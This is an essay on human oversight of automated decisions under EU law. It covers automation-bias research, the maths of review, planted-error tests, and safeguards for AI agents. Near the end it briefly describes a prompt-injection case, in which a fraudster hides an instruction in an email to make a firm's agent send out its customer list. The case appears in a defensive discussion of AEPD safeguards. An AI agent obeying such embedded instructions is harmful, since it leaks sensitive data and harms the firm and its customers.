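ETIAS automates only the favourable outcome, which is the simplest pattern. German law similarly lets insurers' software grant claims in full. This pattern saves staff time because most cases are easy. If a million people apply and 5 percent produce a match, officials examine only 50,000 applications. A mistaken approval can still be dangerous, but border guards get another chance to stop the traveller.

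This works only if it is clear which outcome is favourable, as approval is in ETIAS. Refusing a payment is bad for a customer making a legitimate payment but good for one deceived by a fraudster, and the bank doesn't know which it is dealing with. Similarly, leaving a post online pleases its author but may harm the person it defames.

The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make decisions with grave outcomes, so lawmakers must define in advance which outcomes are grave. However, many small decisions can together cost a worker more than one large decision. If a driver earns 120 euros a day, a suspension of five working days costs him 600 euros, and a person must make that decision. If a change in the pricing software reduces his earnings by 5 euros a day, he loses 1,250 euros over 250 working days, but the software may make each of those pricing decisions alone.

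Platforms and banks act first, and a person reviews the decision if someone complains. Lawmakers accept this where waiting could do harm, for example by leaving a terrorist video online. It is also cheaper than reviewing every decision, because a company needs only enough reviewers to handle the complaints. This means that a company saves money if complaining is difficult. A correction can also come too late to help, as when a platform does not restore a post about Saturday's demonstration until Monday.

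The time available does not fully explain why lawmakers require human review before some decisions and only after others. A ride-hailing platform must have a person decide before it closes a driver's account. The DSA does not stop a video platform from letting software close the account of someone who earns her living from her videos, and involving staff only if she complains. Both people lose their income, and in most cases both companies could wait an hour for an employee to review the case.

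## Do human reviewers catch a machine's errors?

All of these laws rest on the assumption that a reviewer will notice when the machine is wrong. In 2022, Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, compared that assumption with the available research, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Later experiments show that reviewers catch some errors, especially if they know the subject well, but often miss others while feeling confident.

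### Green's case against oversight policies

Twenty of the 41 policies restricted solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion. Seven required "meaningful" human input but set no standard for telling whether the input was meaningful.

In the research Green reviewed, people often accepted an algorithm's wrong advice and rejected its correct advice. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

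Green relates this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Green's second criticism is that oversight policies "legitimize" flawed systems. A legislature that doubts a risk score can allow its use on the condition that judges consider it carefully, without improving the score itself. If something goes wrong, the person closest to the decision gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the people who chose to use such a system more responsible than the officers who operated it.

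Professionals may be better reviewers than some of the early evidence suggests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias gave experts tasks from their own field.

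### Hiring and lending in Germany and Italy

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose between applicants for a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay.

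Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well. About a third decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a model that took both into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

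Despite this warning, they followed the discriminatory model as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided without a model favoured women, those given the fair model favoured neither sex, and those given the discriminatory model favoured men. The discriminatory model also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality.

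But the professionals often overrode the models. Even when a model's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either model. Rejecting a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment is known as algorithm aversion. Overriding the models did not make the decisions fair, because the professionals did so partly to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and such preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one.

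The experiment is strong evidence about reviewers who have only the information given to the model, but weaker evidence about a loan officer who can call an applicant or ask for another document. In follow-up interviews, participants named this ability to assess a person's specific situation as their main advantage over AI. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so extra information might not be enough.

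The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's own summary, recommends setting clear guidelines on when to override a model and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. Few other experiments compare the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by both together, as Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out in a study of hiring.

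### Following wrong advice

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is one of the clearest demonstrations of automation bias among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

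More recent results are less dramatic. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone first, then with a real AI system after a two-week break. In about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Overall, the AI still improved the experts' accuracy.

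The 7 percent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the advice was right, while the radiologists' 19.8 and 45.5 percent cover only cases where the advice was wrong. The overall rate of automation bias can therefore be low even if the risk is high in the few cases where the machine fails.

Reviewers also find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers corrected 82 percent of mistakes such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 percent of the mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules to detect. A loan officer may similarly notice a misplaced comma in an applicant's income but miss that the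 model handles freelance income incorrectly.

### Time pressure and rare failures

In the pathology experiment, the experts had limited time for half of the images. Time pressure did not make them accept wrong advice more often, but it made them rely on the AI more, so their wrong answers were further from the truth. The AI's help also made up for some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying.

A system that rarely fails is hard to monitor. People become more likely to miss problems as the problems get rarer and the watch gets longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this drop in attention, called the vigilance decrement, as well documented. Operators also check a machine less when it has been reliable, which is reasonable until it makes a serious mistake.

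Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether 36 people working with an AI coding agent would catch its errors. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have missed something.

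A visible failure seemed to make the participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is general, an overseer who has just dealt with an alarm may be watchful for a few minutes but miss an error that triggers no alarm later that day.

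In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States struck and killed Elaine Herzberg after just under 20 minutes in autonomous mode. The car had alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine, which attributed the accident to the operator's complacency. Even an attentive person could hardly have responded in that time, but the operator could have been watching the road before the alert.

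### When review helps

Green himself mentions a case in which staff caught many of the machine's errors. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored the risk to a child when someone reported possible neglect. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and in 2020 De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers were less likely to follow those scores. The workers had heard what the caller said, which the tool did not use. This supports requiring reviewers to consider information that the software does not.

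Expertise also helps reviewers catch errors. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 percent. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference, so subject knowledge seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in 9.0 percent of cases among the American public and 3.9 percent among cadets at the West Point military academy. Either the cadets' training or the academy's selection of students may explain the gap. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias.

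More time may also help. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures do not prove that slower reviewers catch more errors.

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the machine's answer. Green considers this promising because experiments have shown that it can improve joint decisions. It keeps the reviewer's mistakes more independent of the machine's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a person who misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI that misses 40 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss only 8 percent of hazards, but if the person simply trusts the AI, together they miss 40 percent.

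The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch a machine's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. But *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports better results from explanations about fairness in an experiment on parole decisions. An explanation may help most if it draws attention to the kind of error the reviewer is supposed to find.

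The effort of disagreeing also affects whether reviewers catch errors. When Beck and colleagues required workers to enter the correct figure each time they rejected the AI's, the workers missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect. An employer that requires a written justification for every override, but none for an approval, may similarly discourage its reviewers from correcting the machine.

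### Does review lower the total number of errors?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among many harmless cases. Two rates therefore matter in judging a reviewer: the share of the machine's errors she catches and the share of its correct decisions she wrongly overrides.

Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. An employee reviews every decision and can reverse it. If she catches 40 percent of the errors, roughly the rate in the coding experiment, she corrects 20 and leaves 30. If she also wrongly overrides 2 percent of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19 new errors. Her review then reduces the total from 50 errors to 49.

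| Errors caught | Correct decisions overridden | Machine errors left | New errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 40% | 6% | 30 | 57 | 87 |
| 80% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 80% | 6% | 10 | 57 | 67 |

A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors still adds more errors than she removes if she overrides 6 percent of the correct decisions. There are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so review reduces the total number of errors only if the percentage of errors she catches is more than 19 times the percentage of correct decisions she overrides. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors must therefore override less than about 4.2 percent of the correct decisions, and one who catches 40 percent must override less than about 2.1 percent.

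A more accurate model is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the model gets only ten of the 1,000 applications wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors and overrides 2 percent of the correct decisions leaves two errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from ten to about 22. The vigilance research suggests that the reviewer would also catch a smaller share of errors as they became rarer.

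A reviewer could instead check only the doubtful cases. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 applications, and 30 of them are among 100 applications it can identify as uncertain. A reviewer who corrects 80 percent of errors but wrongly changes 6 percent of correct decisions would fix 24 errors in that group and add about four, reducing the total to around 30. If she reviewed all 1,000 applications, the total would rise to 67. Sterz and colleagues describe a related technique in which the system decides alone when only one answer is plausible and otherwise gives a person a short list to choose from. For some tasks, this made joint decisions more accurate. However, nobody reviews the errors the model makes confidently, which are the other 20 in this example.

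Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. If wrongly refusing a loan does ten times as much harm as wrongly granting one, a lender could have the employee review only refusals, accepting many mistaken approvals to prevent a few mistaken refusals. The applicant may also have an interest in being heard by a person, even if this does not improve the average result.

### How an authority could test oversight

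An authority checking whether a lender's oversight works can start with a checklist. This can quickly confirm that reviewers have been trained, know about automation bias and are allowed to override the model, the kinds of ability that Article 14 of the AI Act covers. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choices after the fact. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals who used the discriminatory model would have passed the awareness item because the researchers had warned them.

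A more direct method is to plant errors among the real cases, as the EDPS suggests. The lender could, for example, alter the income in a copied application so that the model's recommendation is clearly wrong. The test also needs cases where the recommendation is known to be correct, because without them a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The planted errors should resemble real ones. A test made up only of swapped digits would overstate how many errors reviewers catch, as the greenhouse gas experiment suggests. Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, since reviewers who see a mistake in every third file will be unusually alert. Tests for rare errors must therefore be very large. Even 50 planted errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 20 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 28 and 54 percent. Planting 50 errors takes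 1,000 cases if one case in twenty contains an error, and 50,000 if one in a thousand does.

For many real decisions, nobody knows the right answer. A lender, for example, never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Laux and Ruschemeier consider automation bias hard to prove in practice partly for this reason. Testing reviewers with planted errors avoids the problem because the tester knows what is wrong with each file. To test for discrimination, the authority could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality. If reviewers approve more of the men's applications, the authority has evidence of discrimination without needing to know which applicants would have repaid.

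Such tests require expertise and money, which is especially burdensome for small companies. The results may not apply to another workplace, and the company may have to repeat the test when it updates the model or replaces its staff. An authority could therefore use checklists widely and reserve experiments for unclear results or systems that can do serious harm. It could also compare the model alone, the reviewer alone and the two together to see whether the review adds anything. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight where such tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse.

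## Can a duty of human review bind a system faster than any reviewer?

Tests of human oversight make sense only if a reviewer has time to open the file. Nobody has that time before a fraud model refuses an instant payment. A duty of human review can still bind the company that uses the system, but the company may be unable to comply.

### Legal force and practical effect

Article 22 of the GDPR has no exemption for speed. It may apply to recommender systems, which take a fraction of a second to choose the posts a platform shows each user. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that such a choice is a decision under Article 22, especially if it can have serious consequences for the user.

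A rule works as a ban when it applies to a system that cannot comply. Suppose a law required an employee to approve every refusal of an instant transfer. Nobody could do this properly within ten seconds, so banks would have to stop refusing these transfers, including fraudulent ones, which would remove a protection that depends on speed. The Platform Work Directive also effectively bans suspensions by software alone, but a platform can comply by waiting a few minutes for an employee, so the rule only slows it down.

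Under an old legal maxim, nobody is bound to do the impossible. A bank could appeal to this maxim because EU law sets the ten-second limit for instant payments, but a ride-hailing company could not, because it chose how fast its software suspends drivers.

If no company can honestly meet a duty of human review, some will keep their systems running at full speed and hire someone to click "approve". Those companies will have an advantage over the ones that refuse to pretend, unless an authority checks what the reviewers do.

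### The time until harm is permanent

For the person affected, the speed of the decision usually matters less than how soon the harm becomes irreversible. A later review can prevent lasting harm if:

*time to notice + time in the queue + time for the review < time until the harm is irreversible*

Suppose the Portuguese customer's bank refuses the deposit at seven on Saturday evening. The customer complains at once, and an analyst clears the payment shortly after nine on Monday, about 38 hours later. The customer can still get the flat if the landlord waits until Monday afternoon, but not if the landlord signs with someone else on Sunday. It would make little difference if the model had taken an hour to decide.

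The harm done by a delayed review also varies among removed posts. Suppose a platform's filter deletes two posts in the same second. One is a tenant's complaint about mould, which will be nearly as useful if the platform restores it a week later. The other is a candidate's reply to a false rumour on the evening before an election, which will be almost useless once the polls close. Delay in removing a post can also do permanent harm, as when people copy an intimate photo before the platform takes it down.

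The harm from a market order becomes hard to reverse almost as soon as the algorithm acts. Once the exchange has matched a buyer with a seller, other traders respond to the new price, and the exchange cancels trades only in exceptional cases. Only limits set in advance can prevent a loss like the Swedish saver's 600 euros in the flash crash, but money can make up for it afterwards. No payment could restore the candidate's audience on the eve of the election, so lawmakers should also consider whether compensation would repair the harm.

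Some harm has no single deadline. A suspended driver loses income every day, so a review that comes too late to save the first day's earnings can still save the next day's. Companies rarely know how urgent a case is, but they could ask. If the message refusing a payment let customers say when they needed the money to arrive, analysts could review an urgent payment, such as a deposit, before less urgent ones.

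### How many reviewers would a bank need?

Suppose a large bank handles 2 million instant payments a day and its model blocks 0.3 percent of them. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per payment and works seven hours a day can review 42.

| What the bank reviews | Payments per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 2,000,000 | About 47,600 |
| Every blocked payment | 6,000 | About 143 |
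| The 5 percent of blocked payments that customers contest | 300 | About 7 |

Reviewing every payment would be far too expensive, but the bank could afford to have a person review every block. Keeping 143 reviewers on duty every day of the year would take about 237 employees who each work 220 days. At 60,000 euros each, they would cost about 14 million euros a year, or two cents per payment. They could review each block on the same day, though not within the ten seconds.

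A bank that reviews only contested blocks saves most of this money but misses most of the wrong blocks. If 80 percent of the blocks are wrong, which is plausible because fraud is so rare, the model blocks 4,800 honest payments a day. Customers contest only 300 blocks a day, so at least 4,500 wrong blocks go unreviewed. Some of the affected customers pay another way, but others may not know that they can complain.

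One additional reviewer could check 42 randomly chosen uncontested blocks a day. After a week she would have checked 294, enough to estimate the share of wrong blocks to within about five percentage points. This would help few of the customers directly, but the bank could no longer assume that a customer who did not complain was a fraudster.

### Forbid what nobody can review

Lawmakers could forbid automated systems from making serious decisions that no person can review in time. The case for this is strongest when a wrong decision does grave harm and speed brings little benefit, as when a platform closes a driver's account. EU lawmakers took this approach in the Platform Work Directive, and the Court of Justice came close to it when it barred self-learning systems from screening air passengers. Green also wants "red lines" for some government algorithms, though not because they are fast.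 He would ban police facial recognition because he thinks neither greater accuracy nor better oversight could make it acceptable.

The main objection to a ban is that it also removes protection that only a fast system can provide. In the bank example, 1,200 of the 6,000 daily blocks stop real fraud. If each fraud would have cost a customer 1,000 euros, letting those payments through would cost customers 1.2 million euros a day. The other 4,800 blocks are wrong, but a ban would still do more harm than good unless each wrong block caused more than 250 euros of harm on average.

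### Review the decision afterwards

Human review after a decision takes effect, which the GDPR and the DSA already require in many cases, works best when the company can fully reverse the decision and the person affected has information that the machine lacked. It also costs little, since the bank needs only about seven reviewers for contested blocks.

*AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) objects that oversight after an action is complete is merely an audit. That is true when a file has been permanently deleted, but an employee who reopens a driver's account within the hour has reversed the decision.

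A more serious objection is that this kind of review mainly helps people who complain. The bank could respond by using each successful complaint to look for similar errors. If an analyst finds that the model wrongly treated a landlord's new account as suspicious, she could search for other payments it blocked for the same reason and review those too.

### Set limits on the whole system

People can set limits beforehand on decisions that are both very fast and hard to reverse. Baum and Laux argue that this kind of control may still work for AI agents that are too fast, opaque or numerous for people to monitor. EU trading law already relies on such limits.

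Baum and Laux count a limit as human involvement in a running system only if people can revise it in response to how the system behaves. Otherwise it is part of the design. A bank that chooses a fraud threshold once and leaves it in place for years does not meet that standard.

The main objection to system-level oversight is that it can miss serious harm to individuals. A bank might block 0.3 percent of payments every month, well within its limits, while most of the payments it blocks wrongly are those of recent immigrants with new accounts. The bank could detect this by comparing groups of customers, but the comparison would not give any affected customer a hearing.

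### Require proof before use

Green would presume that human oversight does not work and require government agencies to prove otherwise before they use an algorithm. An agency would first have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm. A prediction may be suitable, but a decision that weighs conflicting aims in an unusual case needs human discretion. The agency would also have to show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to scrutiny.

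If people were to work with the algorithm, the agency would test the two together. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went into use. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Once the system was in use, the agency would keep monitoring how staff worked with the algorithm.

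The strongest argument for this approach is that it makes the leaders who choose a system accountable for it before it can harm anyone. A bank could adapt the approach to a fraud model that acts faster than any reviewer by proving that staff would notice a fault and switch the model off before it had blocked, say, 500 legitimate payments. If the faulty model wrongly blocked 4,800 payments a day, staff would have two and a half hours.

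In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, doubts that authorities can verify people's ability to override a system. He argues that authorities can observe only procedures, such as whether a company has trained its staff. The ability also fades when a system works well, because people stop practising, so a test done before launch may soon be out of date.

As an alternative, Bauer examines contracts in which the provider promises to pay if its service fails. The promised sum must exceed the loss, because clients cannot always prove a failure. If a failure costs a client 1,000 euros and the client can prove it half the time, the provider must promise 2,000 euros for the client to break even on average. But courts may refuse to enforce more than the actual loss. Bauer's doubt about verification also goes too far, since an authority can repeat a test with planted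 errors every few months to see whether the staff still catch them.

### Let machines do the checking

A second machine can check every decision as fast as the first makes it. In May 2026, Lorenzo Cotino, the president of Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), said that AI would require more human control, but that much of the supervision would have to be automated because it already exceeds what people can do (apd.cat, *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control*, 2026).

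Suppose the bank adds a second model that, within the ten seconds, releases 60 percent of the wrongly blocked payments and 5 percent of the rightly blocked ones. Each day, 2,880 more legitimate payments would go through, along with 60 more fraudulent ones. Few human review teams could match these results, and none could do so in the time available.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both learned from the same past cases, they may wrongly flag the same honest customers. In Bauer's model, failures are harder to prove when the checking system and the system it checks use the same AI model. An automated check also cannot replace the human intervention that Article 22(3) requires.

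### Accuracy, dignity and accountability

People disagree about these answers partly because they want a human involved for different reasons. A reviewer wanted for accuracy is useful only if she reduces errors or the harm they cause. The law professor Aziz Huq took a similar view in his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*. He found the case for a general right to a human decision weak and preferred a right to a well-designed machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality.

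Others think that an automated decision can wrong someone even when it is correct. Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that individual justice means judging each case on its own merits, which requires human judgment. A credit model scores an applicant by what similar people did. On this view, the applicant is entitled to have a person consider her circumstances, even if that person also refuses the loan. Green accepts some of both arguments. He allows that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but wants human judgment where a decision raises ethical questions or depends on context.

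The third reason is accountability, which means that someone answers for the result. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if she is morally responsible, which requires enough power, knowledge and self-control to act. An employee who watches a system make a decision every 50 milliseconds and cannot intervene in time is not responsible for those decisions. As Green argued about the Detroit police, the people who chose the system are more responsible than its operator.

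| Reason for wanting a human | Answers it supports | What would not satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Proof before use, system limits and machine checks; human review if tests show that it helps | A reviewer who adds more errors than she removes |
| Dignity | A ban on deciding grave cases by machine alone; otherwise, review afterwards with a real hearing | System limits or machine checks alone |
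| Accountability | Proof before use and system limits, with named managers responsible; review afterwards with reasons | A reviewer who has no power to change the result |

Suppose software wrongly refuses ten of every 1,000 benefit claims, while officials deciding the same claims wrongly refuse twenty. The software is the better choice on accuracy alone. Requiring a human decision for the sake of dignity would mean ten more wrong refusals, and those ten claimants might reasonably object. Letting claimants ask for a human decision afterwards is a better compromise, because the office keeps the lower error rate and anyone who wants a hearing can have one. But it only works if the office pays claimants enough to live on while they wait.

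Courts can contradict themselves when they mix these reasons. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing defendants, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that if the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about errors and due process.

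### AI agents that act for a firm

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as searching the web, sending emails and making payments. The ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, expects that people's own agents could soon pay for goods and book flights. According to SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI*, the regulator expects agents to increase automated decision-making. Organisations that use agents remain responsible for complying with data protection law.

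The AEPD's February 2026 guidance on agents states that using an agent does not always lead to a decision under Article 22. If a furniture maker's agent orders 500 hinges from a wholesaler, it is not making a decision about an individual. If the same agent ends the contract of a self-employed carpenter, Article 22 probably applies. Negotiation is harder to classify. The agent might offer a delivery driver 5 percent less than others because her past behaviour suggests that she will accept. The effect on one delivery is small, but the overall effect could be significant if she earns most of her income from the firm.

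The AEPD recommends human approval before an agent takes sensitive actions, including irreversible ones such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. Approval may also be appropriate when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users could set their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases made without approval.

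Such a limit can make human review feasible. If the furniture maker's agent makes 2,000 purchases a day and only 40 cost more than 500 euros, one employee could spend ten minutes on each of the 40. But the agent could split a 5,000-euro order into eleven smaller purchases, each below the limit, so the firm should also cap the daily total.

Approval requests defeat their purpose if they come too often. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, an October 2026 guide for individual users, warns that someone who accepts every permission out of fatigue is not in control. According to Hennis, it also tells users to require confirmation before an agent pays or accepts terms, and to avoid the "always allow" option. The guidance from February similarly says that an organisation's reviewers need enough time for each decision, and that the organisation should regularly audit whether the supervision works.

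The February guidance also includes safeguards that do not depend on a person's speed. One agent can monitor another and alert an employee, and a circuit breaker can stop an agent that is stuck in a loop or accessing data on a large scale. Under the "Rule of 2", an agent should have human supervision if it reads untrusted material, accesses sensitive data and acts automatically. Otherwise, a fraudster could hide an instruction in an email and have the agent send him the firm's customer list. The firm can prevent this by blocking the agent's access to the list, or by having an employee approve its messages.

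A firm can also make an agent's actions easier to reverse, which gives reviewers more time to prevent lasting harm without slowing the agent down. The AEPD recommends considering this for some actions. The firm could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, choose bookings it can cancel, or let the carpenter's contract continue until someone has checked the agent's decision to end it.

The carpenter might not ask for a human unless he knows that an agent made the decision, so the GDPR's duty to disclose solely automated decisions matters here too. Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know that the agent can read their messages, though its concern was the use of their data.

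Customers could use agents too. If their agents contested every blocked payment automatically, the bank would have to review 6,000 cases a day and would need 143 reviewers instead of seven. The 4,500 customers whose wrongly blocked payments now go unreviewed would get a review, but some fraudsters would also use agents to contest blocks. The bank would be tempted to let software answer the complaints, but it would still have to provide a human on request for decisions covered by Article 22(3).
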